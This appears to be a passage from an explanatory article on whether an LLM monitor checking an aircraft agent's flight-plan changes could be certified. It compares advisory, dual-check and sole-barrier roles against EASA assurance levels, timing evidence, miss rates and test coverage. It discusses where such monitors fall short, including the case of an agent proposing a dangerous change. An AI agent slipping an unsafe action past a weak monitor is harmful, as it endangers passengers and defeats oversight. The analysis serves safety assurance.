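Suppose an LLM agent on an aircraft proposes changes to the flight plan, and an LLM monitor with billions of parameters checks them on its own GPU. A bad change could send the aircraft into a mountain. The manufacturer could use the monitor in three ways:

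- **As an advisory tool.** The monitor shows a warning, and the pilots decide after making their own checks.
- **As one of two independent checks.** A change takes effect only if the monitor and a conventional terrain check both allow it. If the monitor is late, the old plan stays in force, which is safe in this example.
- **As the only barrier.** The aircraft has no crew and no other check. It sometimes has to turn to avoid a mountain, so keeping the old plan can be as dangerous as accepting a bad new one.

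No authority has published a decision on such a case. The table is an interpretation of the rules described above, and an authority could decide differently.

| Role | Likely level | Timing evidence needed | Could current methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory tool | D | Tests of the required response time; evidence that the monitor can't delay other software | Yes, with a token cap, measured times and separate hardware |
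| One of two checks | C, with the terrain check at A | A well-supported WCET on the final hardware; a safe default for late verdicts | Partly: the default and the terrain check can have proven bounds, but the LLM has only measured times |
| Only barrier | A | A well-supported WCET that covers all interference and is shorter than the deadline | No |

The advisory role is easy only if pilots can do without the advice. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, since people may trust a system too much. If pilots stop checking for themselves because the monitor usually warns them in time, a missing warning becomes more dangerous, and the authority could ask for a higher level.

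The split between levels C and A in the second role comes from ARP4754B, the industry's guidance on developing aircraft systems. If two independent functions must both fail to cause a catastrophe, developers can build one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. EASA's initial limit on machine learning rules out building both to level B. It may also rule out the split between A and C, because Bezzecchi and colleagues report that an AI component's level is not reduced simply because it is part of a larger system.

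The monitor's developers would measure its time with the longest permitted prompt and answer. Whether an authority would accept the result as a WCET at level C is uncertain. The developers would have a better chance with a monitor that answers in one token, because they would have to justify the time of only one forward pass. They could also argue that a late verdict does no harm, since the terrain check and the default don't depend on it.

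When the monitor is the only barrier, a measured execution time isn't enough evidence, and a watchdog doesn't help because it has no safe action to trigger. If the aircraft could safely circle until the verdict arrived, that would solve the timing problem, but a wrong "allow" would still cause a crash, so a single fault could be catastrophic. A model with 10 million parameters might get a static worst-case execution time bound, but it would still be machine learning at level A, which EASA doesn't yet accept.

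### Why a punctual monitor may still be refused

A monitor can meet every deadline and still be too inaccurate. A miss rate of 6.6%, like that of the first stage of Anthropic's monitor, may be acceptable for a tool that supplements other safeguards, but not for a barrier that has to stop nearly every dangerous action.

The manufacturer also has to show that good test results will carry over to new situations. In its concept papers, EASA asks for a numerical limit on how much worse a model may perform on data it wasn't trained on. It also asks for records of how the developers collected, labelled and checked the training data. A company that buys an LLM from another firm may not have access to those records.

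Code coverage, the share of code that tests have run, is a common measure of how thoroughly conventional software has been tested, but it is of little use for neural networks. Nearly every part of a network takes part in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. Such a test gives almost no evidence of how the monitor will judge the next flight plan.

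According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft concept paper would let an AI system with a proven net safety benefit qualify for an assurance level one step lower. This could help a monitor that works alongside other checks, but the draft excludes the most catastrophic failures, so it would not help a monitor that is the only barrier against them.
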